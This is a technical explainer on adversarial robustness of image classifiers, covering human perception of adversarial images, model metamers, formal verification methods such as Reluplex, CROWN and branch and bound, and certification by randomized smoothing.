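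The digit results give a rough idea of how often this happens. If the 50 digits altered by hand are typical, 88% of all digits have a relabelled neighbour within 0.4. Since 87% of digits have a certificate at that limit, at least 75% would have both (87 + 88 − 100), and for those digits the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer somewhere within the limit. A classifier that agreed with people everywhere could have a certified accuracy of at most 12% at this limit, so any higher score would mean that the classifier disagreed with people on some images.

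A smaller ε avoids these guaranteed errors but leaves out more of the harmless changes, such as the shifted 1. This is the trade-off in the paper's title. Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement with people on the relabelled images fell as they increased the ε used in training from 0 to 0.4. Even models trained with ε below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

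Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test set contains few of the difficult images. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and hardly any look like something between a 1 and a 7. Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to show how a network can exploit this. The true label, +1 or −1, is always the sign of a feature x₁, whose value is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature x₂, with the value +1 or −1, does not determine the label but matches it in at least 95% of the collected data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is at least 95% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its decision. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the true label without changing the classifier's output.

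Training on rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts less reliable, and it brought the models' decisions closer to people's. The models trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

The usual limits for photographs are much smaller, but they may not always be small enough. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier at the standard limit of 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which would put human accuracy at around 90%. Their classifier reached 74%, so there is still room for real improvement, but a model that scored 100% would be giving some images labels that no longer fit. The estimate may not apply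 to larger photographs.

### Human perception also shifts a little

Using a limit ε means assuming that smaller changes don't affect people at all. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by building images to fool ten networks at once. They first gave some of the networks an extra layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. The changes to the images were large, up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps in the main comparison. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

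As a control, the researchers added the same pattern upside down, so it was equally strong but no longer matched the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control images. In another condition, with changes of up to 40 steps, both available answers were wrong. For example, an aeroplane might be altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the intended class more often than chance, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

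In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and number of people. They found error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial images than on the controls. With unlimited time, the error rate for cats and dogs was 13.5% on adversarial images and 8.9% on the controls. They accept that the adversarial pattern could have caused some of the increase by hiding important details.

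Their later experiments used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. People saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one version, with 389 participants, the researchers altered each copy towards a different class, neither of which was in the picture. For example, a person might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette and choose the one that looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards the given class 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. When the researchers asked about the other class instead, people tended to choose the other copy, so they were not simply choosing the cleaner image.

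The effect on people is reliable but small. At 2 brightness steps, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, while a network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name the object in a single image, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

Other researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably guess the labels machines give these images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and reports that it dropped to near chance under tighter controls. The reversed preference in the omelette experiment is harder to explain this way, though the effect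 is much weaker.

People almost always keep the same label under these changes, even if their inclination shifts slightly, so a specification can reasonably require a model to keep its class. Requiring its scores to stay exactly the same would be stricter than human perception. But if viewers of an ambiguous picture divide almost evenly between cat and dog, a bias of a few points can change the majority, and there is no stable human label for the model to preserve.

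### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Local robustness concerns images close to a given image. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for images at any distance that a network treats as equivalent to the original. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the values at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural photograph. All later layers then match too, and the network makes the same decision. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

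If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. About 20 people per experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper. At the deepest layers, recognition was close to chance (about 6%), and many of the images looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result with sounds.

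Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their original labels, made the metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant). A robustness score therefore can't replace testing whether people recognise the metamers. A certificate for a small ε doesn't cover metamers either, since they usually lie far outside the perturbation set.

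Metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too, so each network seems to have invariances of its own that the task does not require. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by generating metamers that match several networks at once, which are more natural and recognisable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares a robust and a standard ResNet50 by changing an image as much as possible without changing the network's response. People found the robust network's images easier to interpret, but the advantage shrank at deeper layers.

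Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist changes of 4/255, confidently disagreed. For example, the first classified one picture as a lion and the second classified it as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each picture received ten answers. On pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched 48.6% to 51.3% of individual answers, while the majority of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%.

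The average of about 50% follows from the design, because when two models always disagree over two options, exactly one of them matches each human answer. But a model with human-like categories would have done much better than its rivals, and none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no role in making the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap on everyday photographs is probably smaller.

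### Distances learned from human judgements

Since pixel distance is such a poor guide, researchers have tried to learn a better one from people. In a typical experiment, people see a reference image and two altered versions and choose the version that looks more similar. A network converts each image into a list of features, and training adjusts the distance between these lists until the version people chose is usually the closer one. LPIPS and DreamSim are widely used distances of this kind. An engineer could replace the pixel limit in a specification with a limit on such a distance d:

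for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r: class(x′) = class(x)

A good d would give the shifted 1 a small distance from the original and the 7 a large one. But d comes from a neural network and shares its vulnerability to adversarial changes. *LipSim* (2023) shows that such changes can fool DreamSim, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes the same of LPIPS. A wrong distance can exclude a harmless change from the perturbation set or include an image that people would label differently.

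*LipSim* limits this problem with a 1-Lipschitz network, in which a change to an image never changes its features by a greater Euclidean distance. In a simplified form that compares images by the Euclidean distance between their features, suppose that version A is 0.30 from the reference and version B is 0.50. Altering A by δ can increase its distance by at most δ, so A is guaranteed to remain closer for every δ below 0.20. Altering the reference instead can change both distances, so the guarantee holds only for δ below 0.10.

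This certifies that the distance is stable under small pixel changes, but not that it agrees with people, which only further experiments can test. The 2025 paper on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, builds distances from versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks. It reports that these distances resist attacks better than earlier ones, but it doesn't offer a proof.

Starting from a more accurate classifier may not help. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers, a common type of image network, with human ratings of distorted pictures. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced agreement with those ratings, although they usually improve classification.

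A learned distance also makes the proof harder. The verifier has to analyze both the classifier and the network that defines the perturbation set, and that set no longer has simple limits for each pixel. A more practical course is to keep the pixel limit, set it well below the smallest change that makes people relabel an image, and prove separate properties for brightness, shifts and rotation.

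## Proving that a decision survives every small change

A decision is locally robust if its smallest margin over the chosen perturbation set is positive. A verifier can search the set for that margin one rival class at a time, which takes at most nine searches per image for a digit classifier. It rarely needs the exact minimum, because any lower bound above zero proves the decision robust, and a single input where a rival scores higher disproves it.

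A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work. Its margin over its only rival is:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 2]

The original input is (0, 1), where the margin m is 1.5, and each input may change by up to ε = 1. The two ReLUs, the sum neuron and the difference neuron, output p and q respectively, and m = p − q + 0.5. The smallest margin over all allowed inputs is 0.5, so the decision is robust. The methods below work in different ways, and some fail to prove this.

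### Going through the cases

A ReLU is linear as long as the sign of its input stays the same. The toy network in the background section needed only one formula because no ReLU switched within the limit. Here both ReLUs can switch, which gives four cases.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 |
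| negative | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | no such input |

The minimum in each case is taken over a region that includes its boundaries, where a neuron's input is exactly zero. Each case is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves very large linear programs quickly, but the number of cases, one per sign pattern, doubles with every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

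### Why no fast method is known for every network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all the others.

Their argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. In the network, each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. The clause "A or B or D" becomes:

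1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − D)

Each clause has a value of 1 if at least one of its three letters is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. If some input makes the total equal the number of clauses, the puzzle has a solution.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the published proof. The translation works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these values by adding ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), for a very small δ, and requiring it to lie between 0 and δ. At x = 0.5 both terms are zero, so 0.5 meets the requirement and is not excluded. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

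The other gap was in checking a solution. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the sign pattern of the ReLUs, which is short to write down, and then solve one linear program. They also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

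These results describe the worst case, and the proof uses networks built to encode puzzles. A trained network may be far easier to verify, and practical methods depend on this.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample and delays the case distinctions for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It stores each neuron's input and output as separate variables, allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent, and then corrects them.

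A simplified run on the example starts with all variables at zero, where m = 0.5. The search must bring m to 0 or below, so it raises q to 0.5, which makes m = 0. But the difference neuron's input is still 0, so the search raises x₁ to 0.5 to make that input match q. This also raises the sum neuron's input to 0.5, so p has to rise to 0.5, which brings m back to 0.5. The repairs continue until q reaches 1, the highest value it can take in the set.

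Reluplex then splits a neuron that it has repaired too often (five times, in the experiments) into its two cases. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then q = 0 and m is at least 0.5. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then x₁ + x₂ can't be negative either, because it exceeds x₁ − x₂ by 2x₂, so both neurons are on and m = 2x₂ + 0.5. Neither case contains a counterexample, which completes the proof. Splitting one neuron also settled the other. On a larger scale, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs usually fixed the signs of the rest.

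They tested Reluplex on 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The computation needed varied widely. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and the attempts on the other four timed out.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave the case distinctions to a general-purpose solver. They give each undecided ReLU a switch s that must be 0 or 1. For the difference neuron, whose input z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and 1, the constraints are:

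q ≥ 0, q ≥ z, q ≤ s, q ≤ z + 3(1 − s)

When s = 0, the first and third constraints force q to be 0, and when s = 1, the second and fourth force q to equal z, so the four constraints describe the ReLU exactly. For any neuron whose input lies between l and u, the last two become q ≤ u·s and q ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then fixes switches at 0 or 1 where necessary. Accurate values of l and u make this approximation much tighter. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair with a symmetrical range based on the larger of the two, the average time per handwritten digit rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds. Loose bounds may partly explain why, in an earlier test by Katz and colleagues, the commercial solver Gurobi answered only three of eight queries within four hours while Reluplex answered them all. Their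 encoding for Gurobi used one very large constant for every neuron. Tjeng and colleagues reported that their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.

Exact answers can differ a lot from estimates. For one MNIST network tested at ε = 0.4, a strong attack found errors for 39.2% of the test digits, including those the network got wrong without any change. Earlier certificates showed only that the true error rate was at most 62.5%. Tjeng and colleagues settled every case and found a rate of 49.0%, so the attack had missed a counterexample for about one digit in ten.

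### Bounds that avoid the cases

Other methods replace the exact calculation with a faster one that can only err on the safe side. The fastest is to compute a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. In the example:

- x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 3], so p lies in [0, 3]
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−3, 1], so q lies in [0, 1]
- m is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5

The bound is valid but doesn't prove the property. It combines the lowest p with the highest q, and no input produces both. For q to be 1, the input must be (1, 0), where p is also 1. Interval bounds don't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

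Linear bounds keep that information. CROWN, published in 2018, is the best-known method of this type. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, for which Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, give the general formulas. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1

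(Their paper prints the denominator as u + l, which must be a slip, since the upper line has to reach u when z = u.) The margin rises with p, so a lower bound on m needs the lower line for the sum neuron. It falls as q rises, so it needs the upper line for the difference neuron:

p ≥ α(x₁ + x₂)

q ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 3) / 4 = 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75

Substituting both into m = p − q + 0.5 gives:

m ≥ (α − 0.25)x₁ + (α + 0.25)x₂ − 0.25

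This formula is linear in the inputs, so its minimum over the box is at a corner, which the verifier can find without searching. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution from the last layer back to the first.

| Slope α | Lower bound on m | Lowest at | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 0.25 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 0 | −0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.25 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5x₂ − 0.25 | x₂ = 0 | −0.25 |

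A common rule is to use slope 1 when a neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, as the sum neuron's does. Here that gives −1.0, which is worse than the interval bound. The slope 0.25 is better because it removes x₁ from the formula, so the worst case no longer depends on x₁.

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust the slopes within that range to raise the bound. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the slopes in the direction that improves the bound. It can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. In the example, the bound equals −0.25 − |α − 0.25|, so its highest value is −0.25.

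That still doesn't prove the property, and no other choice of lines would. At the input (0, 0), the enclosures allow p = 0 and q = 0.75 together, although both true values are 0. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately has this limit, known as the convex relaxation barrier. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small MNIST networks not trained with a particular verifier in mind, the best incomplete methods certified less than half of the pixel change that the networks could withstand.

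### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with splitting into cases. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set and stops if it is positive. Otherwise, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one half where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes a new bound for each. It keeps splitting any half whose bound is not positive. The property is proved when every remaining piece has a positive bound, because together the pieces cover the whole set.

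Suppose the verifier splits the difference neuron. In the half where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, q is exactly 0. Since p is never negative:

m ≥ 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

In the half where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, q is exactly x₁ − x₂, so the upper line is no longer needed. Using the lower line for p:

m ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = (α − 1)x₁ + (α + 1)x₂ + 0.5

With α = 1 this is 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. Both halves are now proved, and 0.5 is also the true minimum, reached for example at (0, 0). The best slope has changed from 0.25 to 1. Keeping 0.25 would have left the bound in this half at −0.25, so the verifier has to optimise the slopes again after each split.

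The choice of neuron matters too. Suppose the verifier splits the sum neuron first. The half where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is easy, because x₁ − x₂ can't be positive there and m is exactly 0.5. In the other half, p equals x₁ + x₂, but q still needs its upper line:

m ≥ 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 0.25

Over the whole box, this formula falls to −1.0 at (−1, 0), an input outside this half. The verifier therefore has to use the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. β-CROWN does this by subtracting a nonnegative multiple β of x₁ + x₂ from the formula. The subtracted amount is never negative in this half, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.75, the formula becomes 0.5x₂ − 0.25, whose minimum is −0.25. Because this bound is still negative, this half needs another split, on the difference neuron. Starting with the wrong neuron raises the number of bound calculations from three to five. In a large network, such choices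 can determine whether the verifier finishes.

If the verifier splits every undecided ReLU, each remaining piece is linear and a linear program can solve it exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete, though in the worst case it must check every sign pattern.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BMiner, a method for faster verification. Bounds usually rise as splits accumulate, so each path through the search contains a point where the bound turns positive. Standard tools move towards this point one split at a time and compute a bound at each step. BMiner makes many splits at once, checks whether it has passed the point, and then narrows down where that point is. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

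Splitting a set doesn't always raise the bound. With slope 0, the bound for the second half in the example would be −0.5, lower than the −0.25 already obtained for the whole set. Ren and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines the techniques above, and found that the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths for four of the five networks, but along only 72% for the fifth. The exceptions slow verification but don't make a proof wrong, because a proof still requires a positive bound for every final piece.

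### What the verifier returns

A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. It can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. If the constant in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.5, the input (0, 0) would have a margin of −0.1, and the verifier could stop without examining the rest of the set.

When a verifier times out, it has neither proved that the decision survives every small change nor found a change that alters it. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that more time lets it resolve more cases. Anyone who reports certified accuracy should therefore count timeouts as unproved and state the time limit.

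The usual labels for these outcomes, "SAT" and "UNSAT", can confuse newcomers because a query describes the undesired behaviour, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. "SAT" means the verifier found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means it proved the property.

### What makes a network hard to verify

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many of its ReLUs are unstable than on how many it has in total. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set, and the verifier can then replace it with a linear formula. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can take either sign, need enclosing lines or splits.

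A smaller ε makes more neurons stable. With ε = 0.5 in the example, x₁ lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and x₂ in [0.5, 1.5]. The sum neuron's input then lies in [0, 2] and the difference neuron's in [−2, 0], so both are stable. Interval bounds alone prove that m is at least 0.5. At ε = 1, both neurons are unstable, and the proof needs a split.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1. The figures below are averages per test digit.

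| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Two layers of 200, trained on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500, trained with a different certificate | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

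The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as either, but is still faster to verify than the slower of the two. The network with 500 ReLUs takes the longest, partly because of its unstable neurons and partly because quick bounds ruled out none of the nine rival digits before the main search began. Those bounds ruled out an average of between three and seven digits for each of the other networks.

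How a network is trained affects whether anyone can verify it, so Tjeng and colleagues suggest rewarding stable neurons during training. They also save time by applying interval bounds to every neuron first, then using slower linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided.

### What the strongest current tools add

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, runs its linear bounds on graphics processors and applies branch and bound on top of them. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses cutting planes, and for smaller networks it passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but that rules out some of the impossible combinations allowed by the enclosing lines.

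In the example, x₂ is never negative, so x₁ + x₂ is at least as large as x₁ − x₂. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so p ≥ q throughout the set. This excludes the impossible pair p = 0 and q = 0.75, and it gives m = p − q + 0.5 ≥ 0.5 without any split.

An inequality that links the outputs of several neurons in this way is also called a multi-neuron relaxation. Calculating such inequalities for every group of neurons in a large network takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz calculate them for only a few neurons. They choose these with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split, which already identify the neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than its basic version and running time fell by 17%. The tests covered only fully connected MNIST networks and other versions of Marabou, so they don't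 show how the method compares with α,β-CROWN.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse work across related queries. To find the largest ε at which a decision is robust, for instance, an engineer runs the verifier many times on the same network with different values of ε. Their method records each combination of signs that the verifier rules out. In the example, the search for m ≤ 0 rules out every input with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. That remains true for any smaller perturbation set, so a later query with a smaller ε can skip that half. It may not be true for a larger set, so the method doesn't reuse the record there. Marabou ran at most 1.9 times as fast with these records as without them.

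### Finding the features a decision rests on

The same query can test whether a proposed explanation of a decision is sufficient, as the background section mentioned. The explanation is a set S of features, such as pixels, and it is sufficient if holding them at their original values keeps the decision:

for all x′ in the perturbation set with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S: class(x′) = class(x)

The set of all features always qualifies as an explanation, so only small sets are informative. *FAME* calls an explanation minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

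The basic procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the decision still holds, the feature stays free. If not, the procedure fixes it again. Consider a linear margin with three features, all originally 0 and each allowed to change by up to 1:

m = 1 + 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₃

Freeing x₁ leaves a smallest margin of 0.2, so x₁ can stay free. Freeing either x₂ or x₃ as well lowers the smallest margin to −0.2, so both must stay fixed, and the explanation is {x₂, x₃}. If the procedure frees x₂ and x₃ first, the smallest margin is again 0.2, and only x₁ has to stay fixed. Both explanations are minimal, but only {x₁} is minimum. A program can't test the features separately and then free every one that passed, because each of the three passes on its own, yet the margin can fall to −0.6 when all of them are free.

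VeriX (2023) uses a verifier in this way, and its results depend heavily on the order in which it tests the features. Its successor, VeriX+, uses fewer queries by testing features in batches. Both rely on exact verifiers, which become too slow for large networks. Elsaleh and colleagues also apply their method of reusing earlier results to this task, since it consists of a long series of similar queries.

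*FAME* avoids the ordering problem by using CROWN's linear bounds. These give the most that each freed pixel could add to a rival class's lead, and these amounts can be summed. *FAME* then frees as many pixels as possible while keeping the total within the available margin. In the small example, the contributions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 and the margin is 1, so the best choice is to free x₂ and x₃. This directly gives the minimum explanation. With several rivals, the total has to stay within the margin for each of them.

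For a real network the linear bounds are loose, so the resulting set is sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. *FAME* repeats the calculation on smaller perturbation sets, where the bounds are tighter, and then tests the remaining pixels one by one. If freeing one more pixel produces a counterexample, that pixel must stay in the explanation, because freeing others as well can't remove the counterexample. If the network is small enough, VeriX+ can then remove any unnecessary pixels that are left. *FAME* reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ alone, and it produced such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

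A person can then compare the fixed pixels with the features people use. For the network in the background section that recognises cows by the surrounding grass, fixing the grass pixels might be enough to guarantee the label. The animal's pixels could then vary by up to ε without changing the decision, which is a good reason to distrust the network. An explanation on the animal is less conclusive, because another sufficient set may lie on the grass, just as {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both sufficient above. If ε is so small that the decision is robust even with every pixel free, the smallest explanation is empty, and a person needs a larger ε to learn anything about what the network relies on.

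## Statistical certificates from added random noise

Verifiers that follow a change through every neuron take longer as networks grow. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wrote *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, no exact method had worked on networks of more than about 100,000 neurons. Their method needs only the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. It takes a majority vote among those outputs, and the size of the majority determines a distance within which changes to the input can't change the vote. Lécuyer and colleagues had already proposed this technique, known as randomized smoothing, but with a weaker guarantee.

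### The vote and its radius

Any classifier f can serve as the base classifier. A noisy copy of an input x is x with independent Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation σ) added to each of its values. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return for a noisy copy of x.

Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p, and p is above ½. Then g returns the same class for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than:

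R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of about 0.64. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this radius allows a change of almost 0.64 to one value, or of almost 0.064 to each of 100 values.

To see why the formula holds, fix a change δ and compare two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. All we know about f is that it returns the top class, A, on at least a share p of the first cloud. The worst possible f would return A where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. Cohen and colleagues show that this f splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Measured along δ in units of σ, its region for A ends at Φ⁻¹(p), and the second cloud is centred at ‖δ‖/σ. The share of the second cloud labelled A is therefore:

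Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of size 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the vote, and a change of size 0.64 could reduce that share to half.

The worst-case f is a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. For a linear classifier, the radius is exact. If the toy network's margin formula from the background section, 2x₂ − 27x₁, held everywhere, the input (0, 1) would lie 0.074 from the boundary, and the radius formula would return 0.074 for any σ. Real networks are not linear, so their smoothed versions may be robust well beyond R.

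### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the probability exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often f returns A.
3. Compute p, the lowest probability of A that would still produce a count this high with a chance of α = 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

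Step 2 uses new copies because the class that wins the first count may have won by chance, and reusing those copies would overstate its probability. Step 3 gives 99.9% confidence that the true probability is at least p. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, p is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. If 90 of only 100 copies agree, p falls to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. When all n copies agree, p equals α^(1/n), which for 100,000 copies is about 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. A hundred times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.8σ. (Cohen and colleagues list a model with σ = 0.5 for their result at radius 2.0, which is beyond this limit. Later papers pair the same result with the clean accuracy of the σ = 1 model, so the entry is probably a slip.)

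Step 4 can also abstain unnecessarily, since a class can win with less than half the vote. The full theorem adds an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.45, q = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.18, whereas the simpler rule abstains. But bounding every class at once makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes confidence intervals that balance the two approaches.

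### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may change its answer well inside the radius, so anyone who wants the guarantee in use has to deploy the vote instead of f.

Predicting a class by vote takes fewer noisy copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify with 100,000. A small vote sometimes has no clear winner, and the program then abstains to keep its chance of returning the wrong class below α. It abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can look for a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two classes almost tied, which makes the program abstain much more often. The certificate guarantees that the majority class stays the same within the radius,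 but not that the program will return it, so engineers have to plan for abstentions.

The 0.1% chance of error applies to each certificate separately, so certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 wrong certificates on average. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying that many ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and investigates whether a trained estimator could replace most of the runs. An estimate of p can support a certificate only if its error is bounded. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also try to reduce the computation that certification requires.

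### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images. A network trained on clean photographs usually doesn't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Salman and colleagues later put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the two together as f. A poor denoiser therefore lowers the accuracy and the radius but can't make the certificate wrong.

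*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They are trained on images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where x is the clean image and a differs for each step. Carlini and colleagues chose the step where (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplied the noisy photograph by √a, and used the model to estimate the clean image. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed further training.

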